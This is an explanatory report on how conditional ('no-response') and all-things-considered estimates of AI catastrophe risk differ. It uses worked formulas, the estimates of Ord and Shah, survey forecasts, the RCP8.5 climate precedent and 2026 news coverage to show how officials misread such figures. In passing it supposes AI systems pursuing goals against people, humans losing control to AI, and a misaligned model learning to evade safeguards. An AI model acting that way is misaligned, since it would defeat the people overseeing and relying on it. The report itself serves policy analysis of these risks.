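# Conditional and unconditional AI risk estimates in advice to governments

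## Two kinds of risk estimate and how they are related

An official who takes advice on artificial intelligence (AI) may hear that "there is an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040." Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters all give governments such estimates. By "catastrophe" they usually mean something on the scale of human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.

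The official cannot act on the sentence yet, because the adviser could have written it under different assumptions about what governments will do. If the adviser assumed that governments will do nothing about the danger, 11% is the risk of doing nothing, and a good policy might bring it close to zero. If the adviser expects governments to pass strong laws in the next few years and has already allowed for them, the risk of doing nothing could be far higher than 11%.

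A *no-response estimate* is the probability of a catastrophe by a stated date if governments take no action against it, so it is a conditional probability. An *all-things-considered forecast* is the probability the forecaster actually assigns to the catastrophe after averaging over every response that governments and others might make. Many writers call this the unconditional estimate.

The two kinds of estimate are useful for different decisions. A ministry deciding how large an emergency stockpile to keep needs an unconditional estimate, which takes into account what will probably happen, including what other governments will do. A legislature deciding whether to pass a law needs conditional estimates of the risk with and without the law.

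### What the percentage measures

An estimate of AI risk is a degree of belief, since nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes degrees of belief, which measure how confident a particular person is, from physical probabilities, such as the chance that a radium atom decays within 10,000 years, which do not depend on what anyone thinks.

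Philosophers often explain degrees of belief through betting. Someone whose degree of belief in a catastrophe by 2040 is 11% would consider 11 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the catastrophe happens. It does not matter that the catastrophe might leave nobody to pay, because the bet is hypothetical and only serves to define what the 11% means.

Two well-informed advisers can therefore hold different estimates without either having miscalculated. But each adviser's own estimates must follow the rules of probability. If they don't, someone could offer the adviser a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens.

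People debating AI usually call such a degree of belief *p(doom)*, with "p" for probability. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defines it as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no standard method exists for calculating it. Each figure reflects one person's view of how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make such systems pursue the goals people intend, how well governments and other institutions will cope, and how things might go wrong. A p(doom) therefore often includes a guess about government action, which a listener who hears only the final figure cannot see.

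Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the figure at 10% to 20%. Scribner quotes him as adding that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." The difference between 11% and 13% can therefore be ignored, but it still matters what conditions a guess assumes. A rough guess about a world in which nobody acts can easily be double a rough guess about the world the adviser expects.

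### What a complete estimate has to state

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 paper on the routes from AI to catastrophe, lists what anyone who states a probability of catastrophe must define: the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. For advice to governments, the essentials are the event, the date and the assumption about the response.

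The event being estimated can be ambiguous because people use "doom" to mean different things. Some mean literal extinction, while others include a collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a case that many definitions miss, in which people permanently lose meaningful control over their future through slow institutional change, without any single catastrophe. An adviser who counts that outcome will report a higher number than one who counts only extinction, even if they agree on how likely each outcome is.

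A reader's comment under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, gives an example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning the chance that AI takes power away from humans. Bob says his is about 5%, meaning the chance that AI kills everyone. Bob also thinks humans are 95% likely to lose power to AI, so he and Alice nearly agree on that question without realizing it.

The periods that estimates cover differ just as widely. King notes that one speaker may mean the next 5 to 10 years and another the next 80 to 200, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time. The probability of an event can rise but not fall as the period gets longer, so an estimate that doesn't state its period is close to useless for planning.

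King's list also includes figures that hold only if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). These are also conditional probabilities, but the condition concerns technology. An adviser might think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and put the risk of catastrophe at 22% if it does and zero if it does not. The adviser's overall estimate is again 11%. The adviser may already have assumed substantial government action in arriving at the 22%. Advisers who call an estimate "conditional" therefore need to name the condition.

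The assumption about the response is the part of an estimate that speakers most easily leave unstated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic commentators on AI, dislikes p(doom) partly for this reason. In a thread reprinted in the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote, "You want action-conditional doom," meaning a probability that depends on what people do. He also warned that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world.

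The post's author suggests, at minimum, separating p(doom) "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions" from p(doom) all things considered, because the difficulty of the problem is a different question from the competence of the people facing it. One commenter objected that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so a number that assumes them could greatly overstate the danger. The objection is fair, and it applies to any conditional estimate, because the listener has to know how realistic the condition is.

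Modelers of international agreements need to make the same distinction. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study whether states would keep to an agreement that relies on tamper-resistant controls built into AI chips. They separate the overall probability of catastrophe, which includes the chance that states coordinate, from the presumably higher probability if states do not. A government deciding whether to stay in such an agreement has to compare its prospects inside and outside it, and a figure that combines the two cases doesn't help.

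### The formula that links them

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. If a die lands on an odd number, the chance that it landed on 1 is one in three, since there are three odd faces and only one of them is a 1. The general definition divides the probability that both things happen by the probability of the condition:

P(catastrophe given no response) = P(catastrophe and no response) ÷ P(no response)

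Multiplying both sides by P(no response) gives the probability that governments fail to respond and a catastrophe follows. The same step works for the case in which they do respond. A catastrophe must happen either with a response or without one, and never both, so the two results add up to the whole:

**overall risk = (chance of no response × risk without it) + (chance of a response × risk with it)**

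The overall risk on the left is the all-things-considered forecast. The risk without a response is the no-response estimate. The risk with a response is a *with-policy estimate*, the probability of catastrophe if governments adopt and carry out one named policy. The *removable risk* is the no-response estimate minus the with-policy estimate, in percentage points. The *remaining risk* is the risk left once the policy is in place.

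*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the same multiplication rule to the question of how often a catastrophe would lead to a permanent loss of humanity's future. The paper calls the result an accounting identity, neither a risk estimate nor a proof of cause. That description also fits the formula here. It holds whether or not governments are more likely to respond in dangerous worlds, and it is no evidence that the numbers an adviser puts into it are good.

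Two advisers might each tell the official that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 11%, with the same event and the same policy in mind.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a response | 20% | 12% |
| Risk with a response | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of a response | 60% | 50% |
| All-things-considered forecast | 11% | 11% |
| Removable risk | 15 points | 2 points |

Out of 100 equally likely futures, adviser A expects governments to fail to respond in 40, and 20% of those, or 8, to end in catastrophe. Adviser A expects governments to respond in the other 60, and 5% of those, or 3, to end in catastrophe, for a total of 11. Adviser B expects 6 catastrophes in the 50 futures without a response and 5 in the 50 with one, which also makes 11.

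A's and B's estimates lead to very different advice. If A is right, the policy cuts the risk by three quarters, and a government could justify paying a great deal for it. If B is right, the policy cuts the risk by only a sixth and leaves it at 10%, twice the remaining risk that A estimates. An official who believes B should probably look for a better policy.

Rearranging the formula shows how much of the expected response each headline already includes:

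overall risk = risk without a response − (chance of a response × removable risk)

A's headline estimate is 20 minus 60% of 15, or 11%. Allowing for a policy that nobody has yet adopted lowers A's figure by 9 points. B's estimate is 12 minus 50% of 2, which is also 11%, but the policy lowers it by only 1 point. If an official finds A's 11% tolerable and shelves the policy, the risk rises to 20% by A's estimate.

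For a government deciding whether to adopt the policy, the relevant comparison is between A's 20% estimate without it and 5% estimate with it, a difference of 15 points. A's 11% estimate includes a guess that the government has a 60% chance of adopting the policy, and a government that is still deciding has no use for a guess about its own decision. The 6-point difference between 11% and 5% is useful to an outsider who wants to know how much A's forecast would fall on the news that governments had definitely responded.

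Most officials can only make a response somewhat more likely. If an official raises that chance by 10 percentage points, A's forecast falls from 11% to 9.5%, and B's falls from 11% to 10.8%. The reduction is the removable risk multiplied by the increase in the chance of a response, so the official cannot calculate it from the headline forecast alone.

The headline forecast can also change without any new information about AI. If A becomes more hopeful about politics and raises the chance of a response from 60% to 80%, A's forecast falls to 8%. A's view of the technology has not changed, so an official would be wrong to read the drop as a sign that the technology had become safer.

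The forecast also puts little limit on the risk of doing nothing. If a response never makes matters worse, an 11% forecast means that the no-response estimate is at least 11%, but it could be as high as 100%. For example, an adviser would also forecast 11% if they were certain of disaster without a response, certain of safety with one, and 89% confident that governments would respond.

### What "unconditional" leaves in

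An unconditional estimate still rests on assumptions. A's 11% depends on a 60% chance of a response, on the two risk figures, on a definition of catastrophe and on everything else A believes about the speed of AI progress or the behavior of rival states. It is unconditional only in the sense that A has averaged over the possible responses instead of fixing one in advance. Some theorists, including Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, treat conditional probability as the basic notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In that spirit, A's 11% is the probability of catastrophe given all that A currently believes, including a guess about governments.

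The example treats the government response as all or nothing, but real governments can act late, weakly or against one another. It also attributes the with-policy figure to the policy alone, although the worlds in which governments respond may differ in other ways, for instance because a frightening accident prompted the response. The danger in such worlds may have been greater from the start, in which case A's gap of 15 points would understate the policy's effect.

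## What an estimate can assume about government action

Advisers A and B treated the government response as something that either happens or doesn't. Real forecasters have more choices. They can leave out everybody's response, or only new policies, or the work of one particular group, or nothing at all. From the least response to the most, the main assumptions are:

| Assumption | What the forecaster leaves out | What the estimate still includes |
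|---|---|---|
| No response by anyone | Every precaution against the danger | Only what people would do if they saw no danger |
| Current policy continued | New laws, new money, new concern | Existing laws and practices |
| One group's extra effort left out | The additional work of that group | Everyone else's response, including governments' |
| Full expected response | Nothing | Whatever the forecaster thinks people will do |

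A no-response estimate, as defined earlier, is slightly milder than the first row. It assumes no government action, but that companies, researchers and the public behave as they normally would. The full first-row scenario is hard to imagine, because engineers would have to ignore faults that also make their products worse.

### Ord's two figures

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, used two of these assumptions in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Ord's all-things-considered forecast, which allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk, puts the total over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Under "business as usual," with concern and resources staying at today's level, he estimates that the risk would be about twice as high. He also thinks people might remove the remaining 1 in 6 if they really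 try.

Ord published the lower figure because he thought the higher one would mislead. Business-as-usual estimates overstate the actual chance of catastrophe, since people will probably respond as the dangers grow. According to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Ord also thinks unconditional estimates are clearer, because it is usually unclear exactly what a condition covers.

The objection to Ord's approach is that an estimate which already assumes a response does not show how much that response reduces the risk. Someone who hears only "1 in 6" cannot tell whether the figure depends on a huge effort that has yet to happen or whether effort makes little difference. Ord partly answers this by also giving a business-as-usual figure for the total risk, which is twice as high. But Ord gives no such figure for AI alone, only the estimate of 1 in 10.

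Even together, the two figures don't show how likely a response is or how much risk it would remove. In the formula from the previous section, the drop from one figure to the other equals the chance of a response multiplied by the removable risk. Ord's drop is from about 33% to about 17%. A response that is certain to happen would have to remove about half the risk to produce that drop, and a response with an even chance of happening would have to remove all of it. A less likely response would have to remove more risk than there is, so Ord's figures imply that a response is at least 50% likely, if it is all or nothing. A government would want to know which case holds, because in the first it needs better policies and in the second it needs to make sure that the policy happens.

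Ord warns that each estimate in the book could easily be three times too high or too low, a larger error than the factor of two between these figures. But much of that uncertainty is about things that affect both figures, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI. If Ord has misjudged those, both figures are wrong in the same direction, and the gap between them still gives some idea of what action is worth.

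"Today's level" also changes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord listed what governments had done about AI since he finished *The Precipice*. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley in England, and the US and UK had each set up an AI safety institute. A business-as-usual estimate made in 2024 would take all of these measures into account, while one made in 2020 would include none of them. Ord said that his rounded estimates had not moved far. On AI, he counted better governance as good news and fiercer competition between companies as bad news. Changes like these can cancel out in an all-things-considered forecast, so the estimate can stay steady even when conditions have changed.

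### Leaving out one group

Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has given estimates that exclude further intervention by only one group, longtermists. They give great weight to the far future, and many of them fund or do AI safety research. In the interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (AI Impacts, 2019), he guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists."

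The 10% risk implied by Shah's estimate already accounts for nearly everyone's response. Shah expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically, and expects developers to fix the underlying faults. He also thinks developers will be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. He later explained that people with many perspectives weigh in on any decision this important, and that longtermists are only one of the groups that argue for caution. An official who took the 10% as the risk if governments did nothing would therefore misread it and probably underestimate that risk.

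Rohin Shah's 90% estimate is easy to misread because its condition changed as people repeated it. A comment under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a forum post about an interview with him, listed three versions. The interviewer had asked for the chance that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research." The post gave a 90% chance that AI will be "safe without additional intervention," which sounds as if nobody intervenes. Shah preferred the version that referred specifically to intervention by current longtermists. He also asked readers not to take the number too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%.

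Shah later gave both kinds of estimate. He put the risk at 1 in 10 with no action from longtermists, and said that if their work could halve it, his all-things-considered forecast would be 1 in 20. In the same exchange he raised these figures to roughly 15% and 9%, because he had become more pessimistic about worlds in which AI improves in a sudden jump. He called the 1 in 20 "very made up," and thought that a surprisingly large extra effort might lower it only to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30.

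Shah and Ord both published a risk of 1 in 10 from AI, but Ord's figure allows for the full response, and the comparable figure for Shah was 1 in 20. If AGI arrives this century, Ord's estimate rises to 1 in 5 while Shah's barely moves, so they differ about fourfold. Shah thought even a fourfold gap was small given the uncertainty. The two estimates may also cover different events. Shah counted only AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's, and the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's category of "unaligned AI" might or might not include deliberate misuse, or AI that makes nuclear war more likely.

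Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has made a similar estimate. According to the newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he thought that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could halve that loss. His figure measures lost value rather than the probability of catastrophe, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

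An estimate that leaves out one group's actions is useful to that group. A longtermist donor, for example, wants to know what more money for safety research would achieve, given what everyone else will do. The equivalent estimate for a government would leave out that government's own actions and include the responses of companies and other states.

### Restraint, unenforced laws and accidents

Deciding what counts as a response is harder than the table suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers several examples. The panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters," people with a strong record of accurate prediction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the results of the ninth survey, or Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

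One forecasting question was when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already held back its Mythos model. Some forecasters took this as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in soon. Others argued that governments don't need to step in when companies restrain themselves.

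By the definition used here, a company's voluntary restraint is not a government response, so the no-response estimate includes it. But the amount of restraint to assume may depend on government action. If restraint substitutes for law, removing government action raises the risk less than one would think, because companies fill part of the gap. If companies hold back partly because they fear regulation, an adviser who imagines a world with no prospect of regulation should also assume less restraint.

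A current-policy estimate includes existing restraint, but practices can change quickly. In a December 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, Shah opposed firm safety commitments by companies because ideas about what is safe keep changing. Two or three years earlier, some researchers wanted to train models on more text about AI safety. The prevailing view has since reversed, partly because such text could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. If Shah is right, an adviser should not assume that today's precautions will still be in place in 2040, even at companies that care about safety.

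A with-policy estimate assumes that governments both adopt and carry out the policy, so a law that nobody enforces does not count. In a current-policy estimate, the adviser should count such a law at the level of enforcement that exists in practice. But some laws are untested. When the Wave 9 forecasters answered, the EU's AI Act was already law, but the powers in its Article 93, which allow the European Commission to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, were due to take effect only in August 2026. A current-policy estimate made that May should include those powers, since legislators had already adopted them. The adviser would still have to forecast whether the Commission will use them, so even a current-policy estimate involves some guessing about what governments will do.

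Existing law can also end a protection on a set date. Ord noted in 2024 that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, would expire in two years and could not be renewed again. An estimate of nuclear risk could follow the law as written and assume the treaty would end in 2026, or follow the practice at the time and assume it would continue. Budget forecasters face the same choice with tax cuts that are due to expire.

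Agencies may also be less capable than they appear. Before the Covid pandemic, Ord thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but he felt that neither lived up to its reputation. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had decayed over decades without a crisis. An adviser who assumed a competent response because the agencies existed would have underestimated the risk.

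Even a clear government action can fall outside a forecast's definition. On June 12, two days after the Wave 9 survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release, because the models were already out. That rule is reasonable for scoring a forecast, but an adviser who assumed "no response" would have to decide whether measures like this one count as a response.

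The public reaction to a first serious accident is the hardest case, because most experts expect such an accident. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. A no-response estimate that runs to 2100 therefore mostly describes worlds in which such an event happens and governments do nothing about it.

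Some of the panel's forecasters instead expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The historical evidence for this is mixed. In *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that the Three Mile Island meltdown made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the US. Yet cars kill over a million people a year and have not been banned. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if a small fix to the system could not have prevented it. The response to Covid is also a reason for less optimism. Ord called the pandemic a warning shot, and found spending on defenses against future pandemics disappointingly weak in the UK and worse in the US.

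A legislature that does not act now will often act after an accident instead. An adviser can therefore estimate the risk if governments add nothing until the first serious accident and then react as they usually do. This estimate will normally be lower than one that assumes no response, so the measured benefit of acting early will be smaller too. But an early policy can also prevent the accident that would have prompted a stronger one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They do not conclude that anyone should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident also prevents its harm and may barely change the odds of a ban.

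### A ban inside the calculation

Cappelen and colleagues also show how a p(doom) can include an expected government response without stating it. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research that would make it so, powerful AI's goals give it no reason to destroy people, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. "Doom" here means extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years.

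The paper multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each of the four safeguards an even chance gets a p(doom) of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The paper works through several imaginary characters like this one. Since the ban is a separate factor, anyone can take it out by setting its chance of success to zero, as in the last two columns below.

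| Character | Chance of a ban | p(doom) | p(doom) without a ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25 points |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27% | 5.4 points |
| Ban ("cultural plateau") fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% | 20.5 points |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 7.3 points |

The moderate optimist's risk estimate of 6% is half what it would be without the chance of a worldwide ban on research. A government that decided from this figure that no ban was necessary would be overlooking that the estimate already includes the chance of one. The strong optimist's estimate depends even more on a possible ban in relative terms, since ruling one out makes the risk ten times higher, but the increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

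Even the column without a ban assumes some government action, because Cappelen and colleagues count regulation among the things that the last safeguard, oversight of AI, depends on. The calculation also assumes that the other safeguards would work just as well without a ban. The ban in the model is a very strong policy that has to hold for thousands of years, and Cappelen and colleagues note that none of their historical examples has lasted nearly that long. An ordinary law would not eliminate all the risk, so it would remove less risk than the table suggests.

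### Conditional on progress, open on policy

Wave 9 shows how an estimate can fix one condition and leave another open. The panel gave forecasters two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The forecasters then estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert answered:

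| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These probabilities are conditional on the pace of AI progress. The scenarios do not specify what governments do, so each forecaster had to make their own assumptions about that. The 10% is therefore a forecast for the rapid scenario, averaged over strong, weak and absent government responses. Elsewhere in the survey summary, "unconditional" describes a forecast with no stated pace of progress. A reader could easily mistake a "conditional" 10% from this panel for the risk if governments do nothing.

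If governments do nothing, the risk could be noticeably higher than the overall estimate. For example, if they have an even chance of responding well in the rapid world, and a good response halves the risk, then an overall risk of 10% splits into about 13% without a good response and 7% with one. The survey gives no such split, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. So the gap between 2% and 10% partly reflects how much worse they expect governments to cope when AI moves fast, not just the effect of the technology with government action held constant.

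The panel's forecasts can also be used to check how realistic it is to assume that governments do not respond. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. The expert median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Governments that do nothing at all also restrict no releases, so these medians imply that the probability of no response is at most 50% through 2030 and 25% through 2034. It is probably much lower, since governments can respond in many other ways.

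A conditional estimate can be correct even if its condition is unlikely. For example, a fire officer can sensibly say what would happen if nobody called the fire brigade. But most of this panel thinks the future described by a no-response estimate for 2100 is unlikely, so an adviser who presents that estimate as the expected outcome contradicts the panel's own estimates.

### The climate precedent

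Climate scientists have argued about the same choice for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. None assumed new policies to limit climate change, and the IPCC declined to say which were more likely.

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to emissions scenarios published without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts don't supply probabilities, people with less knowledge or an interest in the result will supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, while future emissions depend on what societies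 choose to do. They thought it better to show what would follow from different choices.

In this report's terms, Schneider wanted an all-things-considered forecast, which a city needs when planning a sea wall. Grübler and Nakicenovic defended conditional estimates, which a parliament needs when voting on a carbon tax.

Schneider's worry proved justified in the next set of four scenarios, whose names had higher numbers for a stronger greenhouse effect in 2100. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that researchers often called the highest, RCP8.5, "business as usual," suggesting it is the likely result if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics had meanwhile attacked its assumptions, especially that coal use would expand dramatically.

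In their *Nature* comment *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and to use more realistic baselines. According to E&E News (*Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*), one concern was that an unreasonably high baseline makes climate targets look harder to reach than they are.

Others thought the correction could also do harm. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper op-ed dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied on an article by Hausfather that put warming under business as usual at about 3°C, instead of the usual 3 to 5°C. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think that would change much of substance.

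The label "business as usual" had been used for a world with no climate policy, a world with existing policies, and the most likely future. These became more different as countries adopted climate policies. Ord said in 2024 that emissions were heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four original pathways, and that human action had brought them below business as usual. He contrasted this with a second piece of good news, that the IPCC had become more confident that the climate is not extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. Action had not reduced this second risk, which had always been lower than people feared.

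In April 2026 Van Vuuren (2026) and colleagues published the scenarios for the next round of climate modeling. They left out the emission levels of RCP8.5 and its successor as implausible. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) responded to the debate in *On the death of RCP8.5* and quoted the new paper's reasons, which include the changing cost of renewable energy. A scenario describes what would happen under certain emissions, so it is not wrong just because the world took another path. But people had called RCP8.5 "business as usual" for years, which made it look like a prediction.

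Warming remains a danger despite the retirement of RCP8.5. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new highest scenario, and that even the lowest no longer stays below 1.5°C. In E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, van Vuuren called the excitement a bit of a red herring, since the most ambitious targets are now out of reach too.

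The 272-expert study behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used "business as usual" as a baseline, as climate research has. Climate researchers could eventually see that their baseline was out of date by comparing it with the emissions recorded each year. Nobody has a comparable yearly measure of how close the world is to an AI catastrophe, so an outdated AI baseline could go unnoticed for much longer.

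## How officials and reporters confuse the two

RCP8.5 began to mislead people when it reached readers who knew its nickname but not the modelers' assumptions. Most officials similarly encounter estimates of AI risk through a news story or social media post, usually without even a nickname to hint at the assumptions. An official may then treat a low forecast as a reason not to act, or mistake an estimate that assumes no response for a prediction and dismiss it as alarmism. Someone may also have dropped the estimate's condition, or added a new one, before the official saw it.

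### A low forecast as a reason to wait

If an official takes adviser A's 11% as a sign that the problem is under control and shelves the policy, the risk rises to 20% by A's no-response estimate. By adviser B's estimates, the same decision raises the risk only from 11% to 12%, so the misreading hardly matters.

An official could also make the opposite mistake. Alarmed by B's 11%, they might pass B's policy at great expense, which would leave the risk at 10%.

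In one online discussion among AI safety researchers, a participant who had collected several published estimates of AI risk thought they were all too optimistic. Another replied that the estimates appeared to be averages over every possible future, including those in which laws and international agreements prevent catastrophe. If so, the low figures are poor evidence that the world can do without those laws and agreements. The second participant suggested asking researchers a conditional question instead, such as whether AI systems that are both safe and commercially competitive will exist in ten years if nobody intervenes through governance. Published figures might also be low because organizations that address a wide public may hesitate to publish very pessimistic ones.

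A third participant then offered a figure of that kind, roughly a 50% chance that things would be fine without any coordination. The others asked many questions, including whether it covered only the period until someone builds artificial general intelligence or all of the future, whether it included the misuse of AI, and whether "fine" meant that humanity survives or that the future goes about as well as it could. The participant had stated the condition clearly but had not specified the event or the date.

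The argument about optimists is sound, but it only removes a reason for thinking governance unnecessary. It doesn't show that governance is necessary, because an optimist might resemble B and think that a response changes little. A low forecast can also be good evidence that inaction is safe, provided the forecaster also says how likely a response is. At worst, every catastrophe in the forecast happens in a future where governments fail to respond, which gives a ceiling:

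**highest possible risk without a response = overall forecast ÷ chance of no response**

The ceiling on the risk of inaction is 27.5% for A and 22% for B. Someone who forecasts 1% and thinks governments have an even chance of responding cannot consistently put the risk of inaction above 2%, and has a fair reason to be calm. But someone who forecasts 1% because they think a response is 98% likely could believe that inaction carries a 50% risk. An official who hears a low forecast can learn a lot by asking how likely the forecaster thinks a response is.

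### The risk of inaction taken as a prediction

Suppose A and B both put the overall risk at 11%, and A puts it at 20% if governments do nothing. If A tells a committee only the second figure and B gives the overall forecast, the committee will probably conclude that A is nearly twice as worried as B. A member may object that governments are bound to do something. A can agree, since A's forecast of 11% already allows for that. The objection is no reason to ignore the 20%, which is A's main argument for government action.

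Advisers encourage this mistake when they present the 20% as what they expect to happen, as people did with RCP8.5. It is fair to call that alarmist.

Actual dismissals are harder to classify. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described warnings of human extinction as little more than fear of data centers and of change. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), he also said that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. That claim is about the risk with a response, although a mostly voluntary one, so someone could accept it and still believe that the risk without any response is high. Michael may instead have thought the risk small either way, and his reported remarks don't settle which he meant.

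### Conditions that appear or vanish

If A forecasts 11% and a reporter writes "11% without new safeguards," readers will think that inaction carries an 11% risk, when A believes it carries 20%. They may also think safeguards would remove the whole risk, when A thinks 5% would remain. If A instead says "20% if governments do nothing" and the headline is "20% chance of AI catastrophe," readers will think A's forecast is almost double what it is. The same mistakes would change B's figures by one percentage point.

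Both mistakes happened with real warnings in the fall of 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity to speak out. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

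Coxon gave no probability. The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was right, and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reprinted both posts, along with one by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote of human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" and gave no number.

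Hubinger's estimate includes an event and a period but no assumption about what governments will do. "I personally think it is" sounds like an all-things-considered forecast, but the remark about not being on track could mean that he was projecting the present course. In a follow-up reported by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, he said that today's Claude models pose little risk and that he fears superintelligence that emerges when AI repeatedly improves itself. This clarifies which technology he had in mind, but not which policies he assumed. The ">" is also imprecise, because "over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

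Others soon supplied what was missing:

- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, on the San Francisco news site SFist, opened by reporting a 10% chance "without proper safeguards." Hubinger's post contains no such condition, and the headline above the article leaves it out. Maxwell also dropped the ">" from the opening, though the article quotes the full post further down.
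- VandeHei and Allen told readers that AI's creators see possible catastrophe "absent a shift" in how countries review and release powerful models. None of the three posts they reprinted includes that condition either.
- Khanna (2026), a post by Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said that Anthropic's lead safety researcher had resigned and given a 10% chance of human extinction. This merged two people, since Coxon resigned and Hubinger, who gave the estimate, did not. It also left out the period.
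- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly and then restated it as "by 2030." The Korea Daily made the reverse change to Coxon's words, turning "by the end of the decade" into "within a decade."

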